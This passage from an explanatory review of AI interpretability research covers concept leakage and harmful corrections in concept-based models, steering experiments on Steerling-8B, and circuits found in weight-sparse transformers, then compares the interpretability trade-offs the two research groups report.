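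Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, though most researchers regard leakage as a defect. A model that identifies animals by their fur, stripes and number of legs will struggle with reptiles if nobody included "scales". It can avoid those mistakes only if its designers allow some leakage, so that information about scales can reach the final prediction without being named as a concept. In an experiment on bird photographs, shortening the list of concepts reduced accuracy more for models that restricted leakage.

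On this view, leakage is *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when users correct its concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging this by training the model to answer well when every named concept has its correct value.

Critics of leakage object that it stops users from reconstructing a model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model whose answer depends only on the named concepts. Those concepts explain everything it does, including its mistakes about reptiles, although they can't explain the correct answer. This defence of leakage works better for someone who wants an accurate model that users can correct than for a rejected loan applicant who wants the full reasons.

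The original defence proposed two conditions for benign leakage. *Sufficiency* requires the unnamed part of the model to retain all the relevant information that the named concepts miss, and *localisation* requires the information about each named concept to stay in that concept's own representation. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, also found a problem with correction. It proves that correcting a concept can make the model's error arbitrarily larger even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

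Correcting a concept can make a correct score wrong. Suppose the right score is 1, the model wrongly sets a concept to 0, and the residual has learned to supply the missing 1, so the score is still 1. If a user corrects the concept to 1 while the residual stays the same, the score becomes 2.

Training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm when users corrected every concept, but didn't reliably prevent it when they corrected only a few, which is all anyone would correct in a model with thousands of concepts. Verghese and colleagues substantially reduced this problem by also penalising the model whenever an additional correction increased its error.

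These results concern models that predict a single answer, but Steerling-8B also combines named concepts with unnamed parts. Its equation gives the exact effect of a final-layer edit on a token's score, but the edit may not improve the text. Madsen and colleagues tried steering the model by adding a concept's list of numbers to earlier layers, and found this unreliable after the main training run. Roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength, a failure they linked to rarer concepts. Further training on steering helped, and steered text then scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the intended concept and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in a prompt to the earlier version had scored 0.91 and 1.59.

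### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Steerling-8B's transformer is *dense*, meaning it uses nearly every possible connection between neighbouring layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the transformer itself interpretable. After each training step, they kept only the largest *weights*, or connection strengths, and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Having so few connections makes it harder for a model to spread one concept across many neurons.

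The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's.

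The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that this circuit still works with the rest of the model removed, and that deleting these connections makes the model fail at the task.

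Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability did too.

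That prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than a high R², because it is about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The simplified models Friedman and colleagues studied often failed this kind of test.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand. They chose these because they looked simple, and each took about a day to explain. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine, so those parts may also do other jobs. Freezing the rest of the network at its average activity is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant value with values from other texts, and the researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

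### The price of sparsity

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters.

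Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Computer chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block waste most of that work. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers believe even specialised hardware could not close it.

In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. The longer-term aim is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Such a model could help researchers develop a general theory of how these systems think.

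*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to individual weights. It found that people can describe the role of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in dense models. One of its test models came from OpenAI's original study, so the result strengthens the case that sparse models are interpretable, but it doesn't show that larger ones would be.

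Sparse models might also help explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with *bridges* that translate internal activity between the two at every layer. They changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the end of lines of code had a weaker effect.

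The sparse model is also a surrogate, but unlike a regression, it needs full access to the target because its training uses the target's internal activity as well as its outputs. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers. For larger models, they suggest that the sparse model cover only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

### Why the two groups disagree about a trade-off

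| | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact part of the explanation | Each concept's contribution to each token's score | The connections in a circuit for a simple task |
| Still opaque | How the transformer computes the concepts, what many discovered concepts mean, and the residual | Most of the network, and more complex behaviour |
| Flexibility lost | Designers fix the list of named concepts before training, and all the training text needs labels | Each neuron has few connections, and the cost keeps the models small |

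Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for interpretability doesn't have to grow with model size, while Gao and colleagues report a trade-off between interpretability and capability. But the two groups measure different things. In Steerling-8B, interpretability is mainly about the last step before the output, and the transformer before that step can be as tangled as necessary. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, interpretability means small circuits, so the restriction applies to the whole computation and carries a far larger penalty. By that measure, Steerling-8B would probably look much like any other dense model, since nothing in its training keeps its circuits small. The sparse models have no named concepts whose share of a prediction could be calculated.

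The groups also vary different things. The sparse models show a trade-off when their total size is fixed, but larger sparse models can improve on both measures. The improvement Guide Labs reports likewise comes from more computation. When its researchers removed the residual from a model of fixed size, which tightened the restriction, the concept share rose to 100% and the model became less capable.
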